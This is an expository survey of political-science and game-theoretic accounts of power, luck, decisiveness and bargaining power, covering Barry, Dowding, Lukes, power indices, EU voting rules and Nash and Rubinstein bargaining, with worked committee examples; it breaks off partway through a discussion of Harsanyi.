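Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. This gives his formula:

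success = luck + decisiveness

In *Power and Luck*, the social theorists Lukes and Haglund (2005) illustrate luck by comparing Mexico with Costa Rica. If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful.

Barry did not equate power with decisiveness either, because whether an actor is decisive depends on what other people happen to want. On his account, an actor has more power if it would be decisive against a wider range of opposing preferences. Under majority rule, Nora can overcome one opponent but not two, while Vera can overcome everybody. If Ben and Cara agree with Nora about everything, she has complete luck and no decisiveness. But she has the same power as before, because she could still outvote Cara with Ben's help if Cara turned against her.

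Barry's definition mentions wants, since opposition means other people want something else, but an actor's power doesn't depend on what those people actually want. Barry suggested that power should matter more to an actor who is less certain who will be on which side. For example, if Nora is sure her colleagues will side with her, she has little reason to ask for a veto.

The numbers depend on what "without trying" means. Suppose Nora could stay at home, leaving Ben and Cara to break any tie by tossing a coin. If they are each equally likely to want either result, she gets her way half the time without voting and three quarters of the time if she votes. Her luck is then 1/2 and her decisiveness is 1/4, the excess that Penrose measured in 1946. Laruelle and colleagues instead compare her vote with the opposite vote, so luck is success without decisiveness. On this reading, her luck is 1/4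 and her decisiveness is 1/2. They think "irrelevance" might be a better name for this kind of luck, which the calculations below use.

### When success follows from decisiveness

If Nora's own vote is a fair coin toss, independent of the other votes, we can derive her success from her decisiveness. Whenever she is decisive, she gets the result she votes for. Whenever she isn't, Ben and Cara have settled the matter between them, and her vote matches their result half the time. So

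success = decisiveness + (1 − decisiveness)/2

This is Penrose's identity in another form, and the last term is Nora's luck. For her, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, as before. Because one number determines the other, several theorists have treated success as decisiveness measured on a different scale. Laruelle and colleagues quote Hosli and Machover, who called the two concepts "virtually identical".

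Laruelle and Valenciano did the most to separate them again. Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Assessing success and decisiveness in voting situations*, argue that measuring either one requires two inputs: the voting rule and the voters' behaviour. They describe behaviour by giving a probability to every combination of votes. Success equals decisiveness plus luck whatever these probabilities are. But Laruelle and colleagues prove that Penrose's identity holds under every voting rule only if all combinations of votes are equally likely. (For Nora's own figures, it is enough that her vote is an independent coin toss. The identity holds for every voter under every rule only if everybody's vote is one.)

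The identity fails when Nora's colleagues tend to agree or disagree with her. Suppose each agrees with her with probability *p*, independently of the other. She is decisive when exactly one of them agrees, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). She gets her way unless both disagree, so her probability of success is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Her luck is the difference, *p*², which is the probability that both agree with her.

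| Chance that each colleague agrees with Nora | Decisiveness | Luck | Success | Success according to Penrose's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

Nora is decisive equally often among friends and among enemies, because her colleagues split equally often in both cases. But she gets her way 99% of the time among friends and 19% of the time among enemies. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her success rises and her decisiveness falls, so neither can be used to measure the other. The voting rule and the opposition she could overcome are the same in every row.

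### Winning with a yes and winning with a no

Success also differs from decisiveness when all combinations of votes are equally likely. Under unanimity, Nora is decisive with probability 1/4 whichever way she votes. But because she has a veto, she always succeeds when she votes no, while she succeeds with probability only 1/4 when she votes yes.

Laruelle and colleagues show how much this can matter using three voting rules for a European Union of 25 states. Each rule required a majority of the states plus a second, weighted majority. For the second majority, the Nice rule used negotiated weights with a high threshold, the Convention rule required states with 60% of the total population, and a Spanish proposal raised that share to 66%. The table compares the first two rules for the largest and smallest states. The decisiveness figures follow from the success figures by Penrose's identity,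 which holds here because the researchers treated all combinations of votes as equally likely.

| | Nice rule | Convention rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a proposal passes | 0.036 | 0.225 |
| Germany's success when it votes yes | 0.063 | 0.379 |
| Germany's success when it votes no | 0.992 | 0.930 |
| Germany's decisiveness | 0.056 | 0.308 |
| Malta's success when it votes yes | 0.039 | 0.243 |
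| Malta's success when it votes no | 0.967 | 0.794 |
| Malta's decisiveness | 0.006 | 0.036 |

Every state is more decisive under the Convention rule. But a government that mainly fears having unwanted laws imposed on it would do better under the Nice rule, where even Malta wins 97% of the time it votes no, an advantage that decisiveness does not measure. The Spanish proposal falls between the two on all these measures.

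Malta's own vote adds very little to its protection from proposals it opposes. When all combinations of votes are equally likely, a state's success when it votes no (the chance that it gets its way) equals the chance that a proposal fails plus half the state's decisiveness. For Malta under the Nice rule, this is 0.964 + 0.003. So when Malta votes no, it is nearly always lucky, meaning that it gets the result it wants but its vote makes no difference. This luck is systematic because it comes from the rule's high threshold.

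### The strategic power index

Steunenberg, Schmidtchen and Koboldt tried to build a power index out of success in 1999. Their strategic power index applies to games in which players choose a policy, such as a tax rate, from a range of possible policies. Each player has an ideal point and likes a policy less the further it lies from that point. The method has four steps:

1. Choose an ideal point for each player and a status quo, the policy that stays in force if nobody changes it.
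2. Work out which policy rational players would end up with under the rules.
3. Measure the distance between that policy and each player's ideal point.
4. Repeat this for all combinations of ideal points and status quo, and take the average.

A player with a small average distance usually gets something close to what it wants. But so might somebody with no say at all, so the index compares the player with a dummy, an outside observer whose preferences vary over the same range as the players' but who takes no part in the decision. If Δ_i is player *i*'s average distance and Δ_d is the dummy's, the index is

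Ψ_i = (Δ_d − Δ_i)/Δ_d

A player who always gets its ideal policy scores 1, and one who does no better than the dummy scores 0. In Nora's committee, the distance is 0 when she gets her way and 1 when she doesn't. Her average distance is 1/4 and the dummy's is 1/2, so her index is (1/2 − 1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. Her Penrose measure is also 1/2.

The two measures give different values for the shareholders who can be played off against each other. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg suppose three equally spaced policies and a large shareholder who can always get her ideal point by making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The small shareholders then do exactly as well as the dummy. The index gives the large shareholder 1 and the small ones 0, whereas the Penrose measure gave 3/4 and 1/4.

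Another of their examples, from the political scientist Peter Ordeshook, shows why they think a power index must take account of preferences. Three legislators vote in turn on a pay rise for themselves, and a majority decides. All three want the money, but each would rather not be seen voting for it. The first legislator votes against the rise. The other two can now get it only if both vote for it, so they do, and the first gets the money without the blame. A count of decisive votes gives the three equal power. Going first helps only because of what the legislators want. If none of them minded voting for the rise, it would bring no advantage.

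### Whether the index measures success instead

Napel and Widgrén object that the strategic power index measures expected success well but does not, in general, measure power. They imagine three voters with one vote each and three possible policies, −1, 0 and 1, with 0 as the status quo. The first voter always wants 0, and the other two are equally likely to want any of the three. The status quo is replaced only if the other two both want −1 or both want 1, which happens in two of nine cases. The average distance between the outcome and what a voter wants is therefore 2/9 for the first voter and 4/9 for each of the others. This makes the first voter look the most powerful, but all the outcomes would stay the same if he lost his vote and a change then needed both remaining votes.

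In their other example, four boys decide how to spend the afternoon. The oldest proposes an activity and the other three vote on it. The oldest boy's little brother comes along without a vote, but he often likes what his brother likes, so on average the group's choice suits him better than it suits the boys who voted. If we use him as the dummy, the voting boys have negative power.

Schmidtchen and Steunenberg reply that these examples build luck into the assumptions. By fixing the status quo and the first voter's ideal point, Napel and Widgrén leave only 9 possible situations where the index would use 81. The little brother isn't a dummy by Schmidtchen and Steunenberg's definition. His tastes depend on those of the most powerful boy, so he is merely lucky. They say the index measures power only if all the ideal points and the status quo vary independently and every position is equally likely,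 as if behind a veil of ignorance, because averaging then evens out the luck.

Applying the formula to Nora with her colleagues' actual leanings shows what difference this condition makes. If each colleague agrees with her nine times out of ten, her average distance is 0.01 and her index is 0.98, although she is decisive only 18% of the time. If each agrees one time in ten, her index is −0.62. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg would reject both figures as mixtures of power and luck, and they concede that the index is meaningless as a power index when preferences are known in this way. That answers the objection, but it fits poorly with their claim that the index offers a unified way to study actual power as well.

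With the veil in place, the index can come very close to measures defined without reference to success. Felsenthal and Machover proved that if proposals are random, a voter's strategic power is her Penrose measure multiplied by a constant that depends only on the space of possible policies. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg welcome the result but point out that in their games somebody chooses the proposals strategically. The index therefore differs from the Penrose measure mostly because it includes the advantage of setting the agenda.

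Independent ideal points don't guarantee independent votes, either. Klößner and Schmidtchen (2013), in *The Geometry of the State Space, Correlated Voting of Independent Voters*, attribute this to the shape of the policy space. Suppose Nora, Ben and Cara are each equally likely to prefer a left, centre or right policy, and the choice is always between left and centre. Each member then favours centre with probability 2/3, whichever of the two is the new proposal. Any two of them agree with probability 5/9 instead of 1/2, although nobody's taste influences anyone else's. Nora's decisiveness falls to 4/9 and her success rises to 7/9. The averaging therefore removes the luck of having similar tastes, but members can still succeed by luck when one option is more likely to be favoured than the other.

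### Dowding's refinement

The political scientist Keith Dowding took Barry's idea in another direction, holding the actor's own preferences fixed and varying everyone else's. In the definition that Lukes and Haglund quote, an actor's power is the probability that it gets what it wants if it acts, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other actors prefer. Power, unlike luck and decisiveness, does not change when other people's preferences do.

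Suppose Nora wants a proposal to pass under majority rule. Ben and Cara can each be for or against it, and she gets her way in three of the four cases. If we weight the four cases equally, her power is 3/4, whether her colleagues in fact always agree with her or never do. Vera's power is 1. But under unanimity, Nora's power is 1/4 if she wants the proposal to pass and 1 if she wants it to fail. On Dowding's definition, then, her power depends on what she wants but not on what her colleagues actually want.

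Taken literally, the definition also attributes power to people who have none. If a proposal passes in half of the possible worlds, a spectator who hopes it will pass gets what she wants in half of them. The strategic power index avoids this by comparing each player with a dummy, and Barry avoids it by counting only cases in which the actor is decisive.

Dowding doesn't rely much on the formula. He told the interviewer Zan Boag that he has no general definition of power but adopts one for a particular analysis. He thinks of power as a capacity that comes from an agent's resources, such as information, authority, a reputation, or the means to make threats and offers. Agents can have these resources without using them.

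### Systematic luck

Nora might have agreeable colleagues by coincidence, but some groups get what they want year after year. In his interview with Boag, Dowding recalls wondering why British governments of both parties had treated farmers so well since the Second World War. Farmers made up about 2% of voters and weren't concentrated in marginal constituencies. One explanation was that farming had strategic importance, so governments wanted roughly what the farmers wanted. Dowding calls this systematic luck, which a group has if the structure of society lets it get what it wants without having to act.

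Dowding's best-known example is capitalists. He draws on the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argued that elections and short time horizons keep any government from moving to a socialist economy. Capitalists in such a system get an outcome they want without doing anything. Dowding treats whether they are also powerful, or only lucky, as a separate, empirical question that depends on whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests.

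Dowding uses the distinction between power and luck to warn against what he calls the blame fallacy, the inference that if some people are powerless, other powerful people must be stopping them. Often the obstacle is a collective action problem, in which a group would gain by acting together but each member has reason to leave the effort to others. Lukes and Haglund discuss one of his cases, the steel town of Gary, Indiana, where US Steel polluted the air but residents may have feared losing their jobs if clean-air rules were introduced. Dowding suggests nationwide pollution controls so that no single town would be at a disadvantage, but the towns would have to act together to get them.

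### Lukes and Haglund's objection

Lukes and Haglund argue that the idea of systematic luck explains nothing and hides power. On their reading, luck means either chance or fate. Chance can't explain why outcomes match a group's interests for decades, and calling the match fate doesn't explain it either. They think unequal power is usually what keeps producing it. How much power capitalists have also depends on political choices. The Scandinavian countries, with their social democratic histories, distribute income and welfare differently from other capitalist countries. Lukes and Haglund say that calling capitalists lucky presents such choices as outside politics.

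Lukes and Haglund also dispute the example. A government's chances of re-election depend heavily on how businesses behave, so capitalists constrain politicians simply by doing business as usual. They see no reason why power should require a deliberate intervention. Investors exercise power when their decisions put people they have never heard of out of work, and the United States showed its power by not ratifying the Kyoto protocol on climate change.

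Lukes and Haglund think Dowding stops his explanation of collective action problems too early. Workers in the United States find it hard to organise partly because the law gives them little protection against dismissal and companies can outlast them in a long dispute. In the American South, racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining with black workers against the mining companies. Other people's power helped to create or maintain these obstacles, even though they may look like properties of the group that fails to organise.

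One of Lukes and Haglund's arguments applies to Barry as well as Dowding, since both define power through what the actor wants. A judge who sentences a defendant or declares a company bankrupt has power because other people accept the rules of the court. The judge's personal wants are supposed to be irrelevant. Lukes and Haglund propose connecting power with interests instead, partly because power can shape wants. The judge is also a good counterexample to Russell's definition, at least if "intended effects" means effects that serve the judge's own purposes. The example is less of a problem for Dowding's wider notion of outcome power, the ability to bring about outcomes or help to do so, because it leaves open whose wants the outcomes serve.

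### Dowding's replies

Barry also objected to Dowding's use of luck, and Dowding (2003) replied in *Resources, power and systematic luck*. Dowding answers Lukes in the interview with Boag, where he denies that luck is the same as chance. Someone who wins a million dollars at odds of a thousand to one seems luckier than someone who wins a thousand dollars at ten million to one, although the smaller win was far less probable. So a group can be lucky even if its good fortune is entirely predictable.

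He agrees with Lukes that power and privilege reproduce themselves. But he wants to distinguish privilege that people act to preserve from privilege that continues without such action, because changing the situation would require a different intervention in each case. For example, restricting lobbying may help raise a tax that lobbying keeps low, but it will change nothing if governments keep the tax low because they independently think it is good policy.

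This is a good reason to keep the distinction, and it answers the objection that luck explains nothing. "Systematic luck" describes a pattern that still needs an explanation, and Dowding explains it by how society distributes resources and preferences. His claim that capitalists are lucky *rather than* powerful is weaker. He told Boag that finance capitalists can intervene but usually don't need to, which by his own test makes them powerful as well. He had also accepted that politicians may hold back for fear that business would intervene. If that fear keeps policy favourable, the outcome depends on what capitalists could do. They are then like a Vera whose colleagues never pass anything she would overturn, and it would be odd to call her success luck.

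The remaining disagreement is partly about who has the power. In the interview, Dowding says that a group whose members always vote the same way may be collectively powerful, although each member has no more voting power than the people who always lose. *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (2021), his response to commentators on the reissue of his book *Rational Choice and Political Power*, returns to systematic luck and responsibility and also discusses how powerlessness depends on collective action problems. In Nora's committee, if she, Ben and Cara always agree, none of them is ever decisive, but any two of them can force the result.

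The same may be true of capitalists. One investor who moves money abroad may have no effect on a government, while thousands who do so could bring it down. But a group that could change the outcome by acting together may be unable to do so, and Lukes and Haglund's point about business as usual matters most here. Unlike striking workers, investors don't have to organise to put pressure on a government, because each of them only has to avoid a bad investment.

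## The view that power depends on what the other players want

A government that expects investors to leave if it raises taxes has fewer real choices than its constitution allows. It can legally raise taxes, but it can't have both high taxes and high investment, because the investors don't want to stay on those terms. Napel and Widgrén think power generally works like this. In their view, we can't say what a player can bring about until we know how the other players will behave, which depends on what they want.

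They begin with a game form and the full set of outcomes it allows. A player's "outcome alternatives" are the outcomes she can select between: while everyone else's strategies stay fixed, she gets one outcome by acting one way and a different outcome by acting another way. Napel and Widgrén write this set as

X_i|R

where *i* is the player and R is whatever restricts the behaviour of the others. Without any restriction, the set covers everything the player could affect, however strangely the others behaved. If R excludes strategies that no rational player with their preferences would choose, the set may be much smaller.

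A committee chair who has no vote but decides the order of voting is a good example of someone whose power depends on what the other players want. Nurmi (2011), in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices*, argues that control of the agenda often matters more than a few extra votes. Suppose Nora, Ben and Cara must choose between a library, a park and a pool. They vote between two of the options, then between the winner and the third.

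| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | Library | Park | Pool |
| Ben | Park | Pool | Library |
| Cara | Pool | Library | Park |

A majority prefers the library to the park, the park to the pool, and the pool to the library. If everyone votes sincerely, whichever option the chair leaves until last will win, so the chair can get any of the three. But if all three members put the library first, it wins in every order and the chair can't affect the result, even though the rules are the same. Nurmi notes that members can counteract the chair by voting strategically, though often only partly.

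### Gaddafi and the United States

How the others behave also depends on what they expect the player to do, which they judge partly by what they think she wants, so her own wants can affect her power through them. Napel and Widgrén find Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, a convincing example. What he could buy with his oil money depended on why foreign governments thought he wanted imported chemicals and engineering parts, and on whether they thought he wanted to destabilise the region. In December 2003 he renounced Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and in 2004 the United States lifted most of its trade sanctions.

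I'd say the example supports only part of that claim.

The sanctions show that what the United States wanted limited what Gaddafi could buy. But the United States lifted them in response to his giving up the weapons, which he could have done earlier. Braham and Holler could say that he had always had the power to end the sanctions, and that his change of mind only led him to use it. This reply works less well if the other players react to what a player wants, whatever that player does. An employer who believes that an applicant wants to leave within a year may refuse to hire her, no matter what she says at the interview. Even then, she is directly limited by the employer's belief about her wants, which may be false, rather than by the wants themselves.

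### Ascribing power and measuring it

Napel and Widgrén hold that we don't need to refer to preferences to say how much a player could change in one situation. But they think an overall measure of her power does need preferences, because it must weight each situation by its probability, which depends on what the players want.

To show that a disposition can have degrees, they compare two carcinogens, radioactive xenon and plutonium. Hospitals use the xenon to examine patients' lungs because the risk is minimal, whereas plutonium is highly lethal. The comparison shows that Braham and Holler need to allow for degrees, but it doesn't support weighting by likelihood. Plutonium is more carcinogenic than xenon even if nobody is ever exposed to it. Chemists likewise compare salts by how much dissolves in a litre of water at a fixed temperature, regardless of how likely each salt is to come into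 contact with water.

The equivalent for voting would be one standard set of circumstances for every voter, which Penrose's coin tosses provide. So a measure of power needs weights, but the weights have to reflect what people are likely to want only if we are asking how much influence a player will probably have.

Napel and Widgrén accept treating votes as coin tosses for some purposes, such as a yes-or-no referendum with millions of voters, where there is little scope for outguessing anyone. They object to doing so for small bodies with high stakes. They point out that the Penrose measure has the same formula as one engineers use to rate how much a machine's reliability depends on a single part, although ministers try to anticipate each other and machine parts don't.

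### Power as sensitivity

Napel and Widgrén (2003), in *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis*, turned this argument into a measure. They compare the outcome we observe or predict with a "shadow outcome", the one that would have resulted if the player had acted differently or wanted something different. The player's power in that situation is the difference between the two. If policies lie along a line, and x\*(λ) is the policy that rational players with ideal points λ = (λ₁, …, λₙ) end up with, one version of the measure is

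D_i(λ) = ∂x\*(λ)/∂λ_i

This is the rate at which the outcome moves when player *i*'s ideal point moves slightly and everyone else's stays fixed. For an a priori figure, Napel and Widgrén take the average over all the situations that might arise, weighted by their probability:

μ_i = E[D_i(λ)]

The older indices are special cases. In a yes-or-no vote, the shadow outcome is what happens if the voter changes her vote, so the difference between the actual and shadow outcomes is 1 if she is decisive and 0 if she isn't. If every vote is decided by a fair coin toss, the average difference is the Penrose measure (up to a scaling factor). A different assumption about the votes gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

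Suppose Nora, Ben and Cara decide by majority what share of a budget to spend on roads, and anyone can propose any share. Nora's ideal share is 0.2, Ben's is 0.5 and Cara's is 0.9. The outcome is 0.5, because Nora and Ben would outvote Cara on anything higher, and Ben and Cara would outvote Nora on anything lower.

If Ben comes to want 0.51, the outcome moves to 0.51, but it stays at 0.5 if Nora comes to want 0.21 or Cara comes to want 0.89. A bystander without a vote who also wants 0.5 is fully satisfied but has no power, because the outcome would be the same whatever he wanted. Napel and Widgrén's measure therefore gives him 0. Nurmi describes preference-based indices, including theirs, as measuring how close outcomes come to a player's ideal point, which is true of the strategic power index but not of Napel and Widgrén's measure.

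But the small-shift score does depend on the player's own wants. If Nora came to want 0.6, she would be in the middle, and her score would rise from 0 to 1 even though the rules and her colleagues stayed the same. Braham and Holler would object that she could have voted for 0.6 all along. However, Napel and Widgrén also allow for larger changes, and the table shows which outcomes each person could get by wanting something else.

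| | Ideal point | Power for a small shift | Outcomes available | Width of that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cara | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Bystander | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 only | 0 |

The range doesn't depend on what the player herself wants. Nora's range runs from 0.5 to 0.9 because those are Ben's and Cara's ideal points. If we average Nora's small-shift score over everything she might want, with all points between 0 and 1 equally likely, we get 0.4, which is also the length of her range. Averaging removes her own wants from the measure, so the result satisfies Braham and Holler's core theorem, which excludes only the player's own preferences. We can't calculate it from the game form alone, because it still depends on what her colleagues want.

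We can also let what the colleagues want vary. If we draw all three ideal points independently from one distribution, every ordering of the members along the line is equally likely. Each member then has a 1/3 chance of being in the middle, so everyone's a priori power is 1/3. This is the Shapley–Shubik figure, not the Penrose figure of 1/2, because the Shapley–Shubik index counts orderings.

### Council, Parliament and agenda setter

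The difference from the older indices is greater if one player controls the agenda, as the European Commission does when it puts proposals to the Council of Ministers. Napel and Widgrén work through a simple case in which an agenda setter makes a single proposal to five voters, who can only accept or reject it. The proposal needs four votes to pass, and the status quo is 0.

The agenda setter needs the support of the voter with the second-lowest ideal point, who is the most reluctant of the four. He accepts anything up to twice his ideal point, because anything higher is further from his ideal point than the status quo is. If the agenda setter wants 0.8 and he wants 0.3, she proposes 0.6. If he wanted 0.31 instead, she would propose 0.62, so his power is 2 and hers is 0. If he wants 0.5, she proposes 0.8 and gets it, so her power is 1 and his is 0.

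Napel and Widgrén average over all such situations, with each ideal point equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. For comparison, we can calculate the Penrose measure by treating the agenda setter as a sixth voter whose consent is necessary.

| | Agenda setter | Each voter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity measure | 0.625 | 0.15 | 4.2 to 1 |
| Penrose measure | 0.1875 | 0.125 | 1.5 to 1 |

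Only the ratios are comparable, because the sensitivity measure is an amount of policy change and the Penrose measure is a probability. The Penrose measure reflects the agenda setter's ability to withhold a proposal but not her ability to choose what is in it. Neither row uses the players' actual wants. Braham and Holler could say that the right to propose is part of the game form, but we can work out how much influence it gives her only by assuming that the players have wants and pursue them.

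Napel and Widgrén applied their approach to the European Union's Conciliation Committee, where the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament negotiate a joint text when they disagree about a law. They put the result in the title of their 2003 paper, *EU Conciliation Committee: Council 56 vs. Parliament 6*. By their measure, the Council has about nine times the Parliament's power. If we ignore preferences and treat each institution as a single player whose consent is required, the Penrose measure gives each 1/2.

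The five-voter case suggests why the results differ so much. The Council needed a qualified majority, while the Parliament needed only a simple one. A body of five that needs four votes bargains like its second most reluctant member, whose ideal point is 1/3 on average. If it needs three votes, it bargains like its middle member, whose ideal point is 1/2 on average. The body with the stricter rule is therefore usually closer to the status quo, and it tends to set the limit on how far policy can move.

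### Garrett and Tsebelis's criticism

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis started this dispute over the European Union in 1996. By 1999, as quoted by Napel and Widgrén, they were complaining that power indices exclude preferences, institutions and strategies, which belong in a political analysis, and include formulas and hidden assumptions that should be left out. Nurmi's figures for the Council when it had 15 members and needed 62 of 87 votes to pass a decision are an example of what they objected to.

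| | Votes | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf, scaled to add up to 1 | Public Good Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10 | 0.1167 | 0.1116 | 0.0809 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.1167 | 0.1116 | 0.0809 |
| Luxembourg | 2 | 0.0207 | 0.0226 | 0.0450 |

Germany and the United Kingdom had the same number of votes, so every index gives them identical scores. But Napel and Widgrén (2002) report in *Strategic Power Revisited* that Garrett and Tsebelis thought the United Kingdom tended to hold extreme views and Germany was generally closer to the centre. A committee of three that decides by majority shows how much this might matter. Suppose two members' ideal points are equally likely to be anywhere on the line. If the third member's ideal point is always in the middle third, she is the middle member 48% of the time. If it is always in the top third, this falls to 26%.

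In *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) noted that defenders of the indices agreed that the indices could not account for the EU's institutional structure. Garrett and Tsebelis thought this was enough to make the research programme a failure. The defenders still thought the indices were useful for designing institutions under uncertainty. Garrett and Tsebelis replied that if we treat all states of the world as equally likely, our conclusions depend heavily on how we divide them up. Nora's score has the same problem, since it is 1/2 or 1/3 depending on how we count her colleagues' votes.

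This objection also affects some of Napel and Widgrén's own figures. The agenda setter's 0.625 depends on distances along the line, so it would change if we measured policies on a different scale, such as the logarithm of spending. Each committee member's 1/3 would stay the same, because changing the scale in this way doesn't change who is in the middle.

Napel and Widgrén agree with Garrett and Tsebelis that voting weights alone can't explain particular EU decisions, but reject their call for a moratorium on index studies. Advising Margaret Thatcher on negotiating a treaty would require information about what other governments wanted, but deciding which voting weights are fair would not, because governments and their wants change. For example, the Penrose measure implies that every EU citizen has the same indirect chance of deciding a Council vote if each state's power is proportional to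 the square root of its population. It would be odd to change the voting weights whenever a country elected a more centrist government.

### A veto that its holder never wants to use

In *Power and Preferences Again*, Braham and Holler (2005) stood by their claim that a preference-based power index is impossible. As Braham argues, being disinclined to do something doesn't make a person unable to do it. The hardest case for anyone who denies this is a veto holder who is known never to want to use the veto.

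Widgrén and Napel (2002), in *The Power of a Spatially Inferior Player*, describe a similar case in a committee of seven that needs five votes to change a policy. If exactly five members support a proposal, any one of them could defeat it by withdrawing support. But Widgrén and Napel treat only the member least eager for change as powerful, because nobody would believe the others if they threatened to withdraw. On their account, the most enthusiastic supporter therefore has no power over this proposal, although it would fail without his vote.

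But an unused veto may have a lot of influence. Suppose a city council wants to spend 0.8 on a new project, and the mayor can veto its budget, which would leave spending at 0. The council knows what the mayor wants and makes one proposal.

| Mayor | Budget the council passes | Does she veto it? | Effect of a small change in her wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a veto and wants 0.3 | 0.6 | No | Budget moves twice as far |
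| Has a veto and wants 0.7 | 0.8 | No | None |
| Has no veto | 0.8 | She can't | None |

Neither mayor with a veto ever uses it. The mayor who wants 0.3 doesn't need to, because the council has already cut its budget to avoid a veto. Her influence depends on the council knowing what she wants, as Napel and Widgrén would expect.

The disputed case is the mayor who wants 0.7. For small changes in her wants, she scores 0, as does a mayor with no veto. Her average is also 0 if her wants vary from year to year but never fall below 0.4. Yet when the council passes a budget of 0.8, she can leave it in place or return spending to 0. By Napel and Widgrén's own definition, she has two outcome alternatives, while a mayor without a veto has only one. A lobbyist who wanted to stop the project would have a reason to persuade her, but none to persuade a mayor without a veto. So she has power, and a measure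 that scores the two mayors equally does not capture it.

Napel and Widgrén are wary of counting outcomes that a player could reach only by surprise. If the lobbyist secretly persuaded the mayor to want 0.3, she would veto the budget and spending would stay at 0, but if the council found out in time, it would pass 0.6 instead. Whether the council finds out affects which outcomes her veto can produce, but she can change the result either way. Napel and Widgrén also accept that the problem doesn't arise if nobody reacts to the player's wants, as in a general election where the parties have already fixed their platforms.

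A score of 0 is still correct if the question is whether the veto affects budgets, given what this mayor wants. If she always wants at least 0.4, abolishing her veto wouldn't change any budget, so someone forecasting the city's spending can ignore it. Schmidtchen and Steunenberg seem to have this kind of question in mind when they ask why an ability matters if it would be irrational to use it. But someone drafting the city's charter has to consider the veto, because the next mayor may want to spend less.

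The council's wants raise a separate problem. If the council also wants to spend nothing, it proposes 0, and spending is 0 whether or not the mayor vetoes it. Braham and Holler would still say she has power, because her veto would matter if the council proposed something else. But their point about disinclination doesn't help here, because although the mayor could use her veto even if she didn't want to, she can't make the council propose a budget it doesn't want. If we are asking what she can bring about now, the council's wants limit her as much as a rule would.

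## The view that power depends on how much each side needs an agreement

A preference-free account of power has the most trouble with bargaining, where two people with identical options often end up with unequal shares. Suppose Nora and Ben will get a sum of money if they agree how to divide it, and nothing if they don't. Either can propose any division or refuse the other's proposal, so the game form would stay the same if we swapped their names. Any measure that uses only the game form must therefore assign them equal power. But Ben may get less than Nora because he is more cautious, more impatient or in greater need, and most people would then say he had less bargaining power.

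### Caution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers choose the division that maximises the product of their gains, where each gain is the utility someone gets from the agreement minus the utility of having no agreement. Say there is one unit of money, Nora's utility equals her share *x*, and Ben's utility is the square root of his share. With nothing for either of them if they disagree, they choose *x* to maximise

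x√(1 − x)

This is largest when 2(1 − *x*) = *x*, so Nora gets 2/3 and Ben gets 1/3. They would have split the money evenly if Ben's utility had also equalled his share.

The square root makes Ben cautious, because each extra bit of money matters less to him than the last. He would accept a guaranteed 1/4 in place of a coin toss for the whole unit, while Nora would want 1/2. Suppose he demands an even split and she demands 2/3. If Ben gives in, his utility will be 18% lower than if he gets his way, so holding out is worth it only if the risk of ending up with nothing is below 18%. Nora can tolerate a risk of up to 25%, so Ben has more reason to give in.

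The same reasoning limits how much Nora can demand. In a bargaining model by the economist Rasmusen, whoever has the larger share loses more if the talks break down, so has less incentive to be tough.

Ben's share wouldn't change if we doubled all his utilities, because the same *x* would still maximise the product. So Nash's theory implies that people get less money if a small amount satisfies most of their desire for it, not simply if they want it more.

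### Impatience

Nash's theory leaves out the process of making offers. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, analysed a process in which the players take turns proposing a division until one accepts. Each player has a discount factor, which is the fraction of its value that money keeps if it arrives one round later. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between 90 now and 100 next round.

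Nora proposes first. Let *x* be her share when she proposes and *y* Ben's share when he proposes, with discount factors d₁ for Nora and d₂ for Ben. She offers him just enough that he has no reason to wait for his own turn, so 1 − *x* = d₂*y*. He would do the same for her, so 1 − *y* = d₁*x*. Combining the two equations gives

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

| Nora's discount factor | Ben's discount factor | Nora's share | Ben's share |
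|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

In the first row, Nora gets slightly more than half because the rules let her go first. The increase from 0.53 to 0.71 comes entirely from Ben's impatience. He accepts her first offer in every row, so he never waits, but he gets less because he would lose more by waiting.

If each round of delay costs a fixed amount instead of a fraction, a small difference in the players' costs can decide who gets nearly everything. Rubinstein showed that the first proposer then gets everything if her cost is lower than the other player's, and only an amount equal to the other player's cost if hers is higher. Suppose Nora proposes first, and each round of delay costs her 0.01 and Ben 0.02. She gets the whole unit. If we swap their costs, she gets 0.01.

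Real bargainers also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* reports an experiment with unequal discount factors, in which learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. To explain how much opening proposals differed from the agreement reached in the previous period, the researchers used a model that allowed for a bias towards refusing unequal offers. Wants could also affect the result in this way, since nobody gains by making a low offer to someone known to refuse low offers.

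### What it costs to influence and to refuse

Nash took the payoffs from disagreement as given, as Rausser and Swinnen note. But people often try to get their way by changing what disagreement would cost the other side. The economist John Harsanyi thought that a measure of power had to include such costs. Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two‐person bargaining*, argued that it isn't enough to measure how far A can change B's behaviour, as Dahl had done. He added two quantities:

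- The costs of A's power are what A has to give up to acquire power over B or to use it.
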